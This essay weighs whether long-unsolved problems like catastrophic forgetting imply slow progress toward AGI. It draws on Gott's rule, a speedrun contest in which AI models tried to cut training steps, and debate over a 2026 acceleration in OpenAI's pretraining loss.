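One argument for expecting AGI to take a long time is that the unsolved problems are old. Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and hierarchical reinforcement learning since the early 1990s, but they have solved neither long-term learning nor long-range planning. Most of the recent money has gone into scaling language models instead. On this view, forecasters who estimated a date for each missing ability would usually arrive at a later date than if they estimated one for AGI as a whole.

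A rule of thumb that the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed in 1993 can quantify the argument. If we know only that something has lasted T years, the chance that it will end within the next t years is t / (T + t). For a problem that has been open for 33 years, the chance of a solution within seven years is 7/40, or 17.5 per cent, and the chance reaches 50 per cent only after another 33 years.

But the result depends on measuring effort in years. If the total computing power researchers have ever used on the problem is a better measure, and that total doubles every two years, the same rule gives an even chance of a solution by the next doubling, two years away. The rule doesn't determine which measure is right, and the two sides disagree about that.

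Brooks (2026) argues in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* that all new technologies need decades of sustained effort. He gives the example of steam engines, which pumped water out of mines from 1712 but became much more efficient only 57 years later, with the separate condenser. He argues that current machine learning may stop progressing at some unknown point, and that work on its successors should start now. However, many candidate successors already have decades of work behind them, so his rule cannot be used to estimate how much longer they need.

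The opposite argument is that the old ideas needed more computing power than was available at the time. That power now exists, so the delay need not recur. Sutskever notes that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors and the transformer of 2017 no more than 64, very few by today's standards. New ideas also seem to spread faster. Hyper-connections went from a first paper to V4-Pro in two years, and n-gram lookup tables went from the Engram paper to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in less than a year.

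These delays look short partly because only ideas that have already succeeded are counted. An idea from 2024 that succeeded by 2026 took at most two years, and the slower ideas from 2024 haven't succeeded yet. GPT's history is better evidence of speed. GPT went from a little-noticed paper to systems used by hundreds of millions of people in about seven years, although most of its parts already existed when that paper appeared.

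Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that much progress may depend on algorithms whose benefits appear only at new scales. If so, today's computers could be too weak for some published but unused ideas, just as the computers of 1991 were for mixture of experts.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of the public training recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They argue that inventions such as mixture of experts mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more computing power. Their result raises the possibility that the next large gain will come from data rather than from an architecture, old or new.

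### Can AI do the searching?

AI models can read far more old papers than any person. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who did not know about the solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself, which was embarrassing when Bloom explained what had happened. The result was still useful, because people looking for these solutions had missed them.

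Forgotten ideas about neural networks are harder to recover than forgotten proofs, because a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but researchers can only find out whether a training method works at scale by running it.

A public contest to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible shows how much published ideas can contribute. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By one classification, techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, while adapted techniques contributed a factor of 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Many of the borrowed techniques were only a few years old, so the contest is better evidence for reading current papers than old ones.

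Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* had AI models attempt a version of the contest that counts training steps. In 153 runs, 18 models worked for up to about nine days without internet access or human help. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record.

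None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. Nearly all the models came up with the same good ideas, but they tested them differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of errors in its own code. Stronger models repeated doubtful tests and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting a setting it had already tried, and Fable found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

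So AI may be most useful for giving old ideas a fairer test, and tests need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Ten times as much research labour, from people or AI, would then speed up progress only 3.5-fold unless the computing power for experiments also grew. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50 per cent after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would want in order to use the added labour. In reply to the strongest form of this worry about computing power, Davidson says that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting such a limit, though he thinks one could still appear later.

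### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's base models began improving much faster in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's measurements of log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token. The measurements cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

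*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports an average loss per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37 per cent (e^−0.99) to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

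The acceleration might mean that AI has begun to find better training methods, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is much less dramatic when spread over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, averaging about 0.04 a year.

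The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, perhaps without correcting for the change, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The newsletter doubts this but notes that the sample is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some gains to come from routine work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Because OpenAI measured the loss on code, such a change could lower the loss without a new architectural idea.

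Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's curve also falls over time, but readers cannot tell from a loss curve which methods produced it.

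None of the gains in OpenAI's or Anthropic's curves is publicly known to come from an old idea. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep the sources of their gains secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that could speed up other developers. The best public evidence that an old idea improved a model in 2026 comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who showed that a model with an n-gram table outperformed a model of the same size without one.
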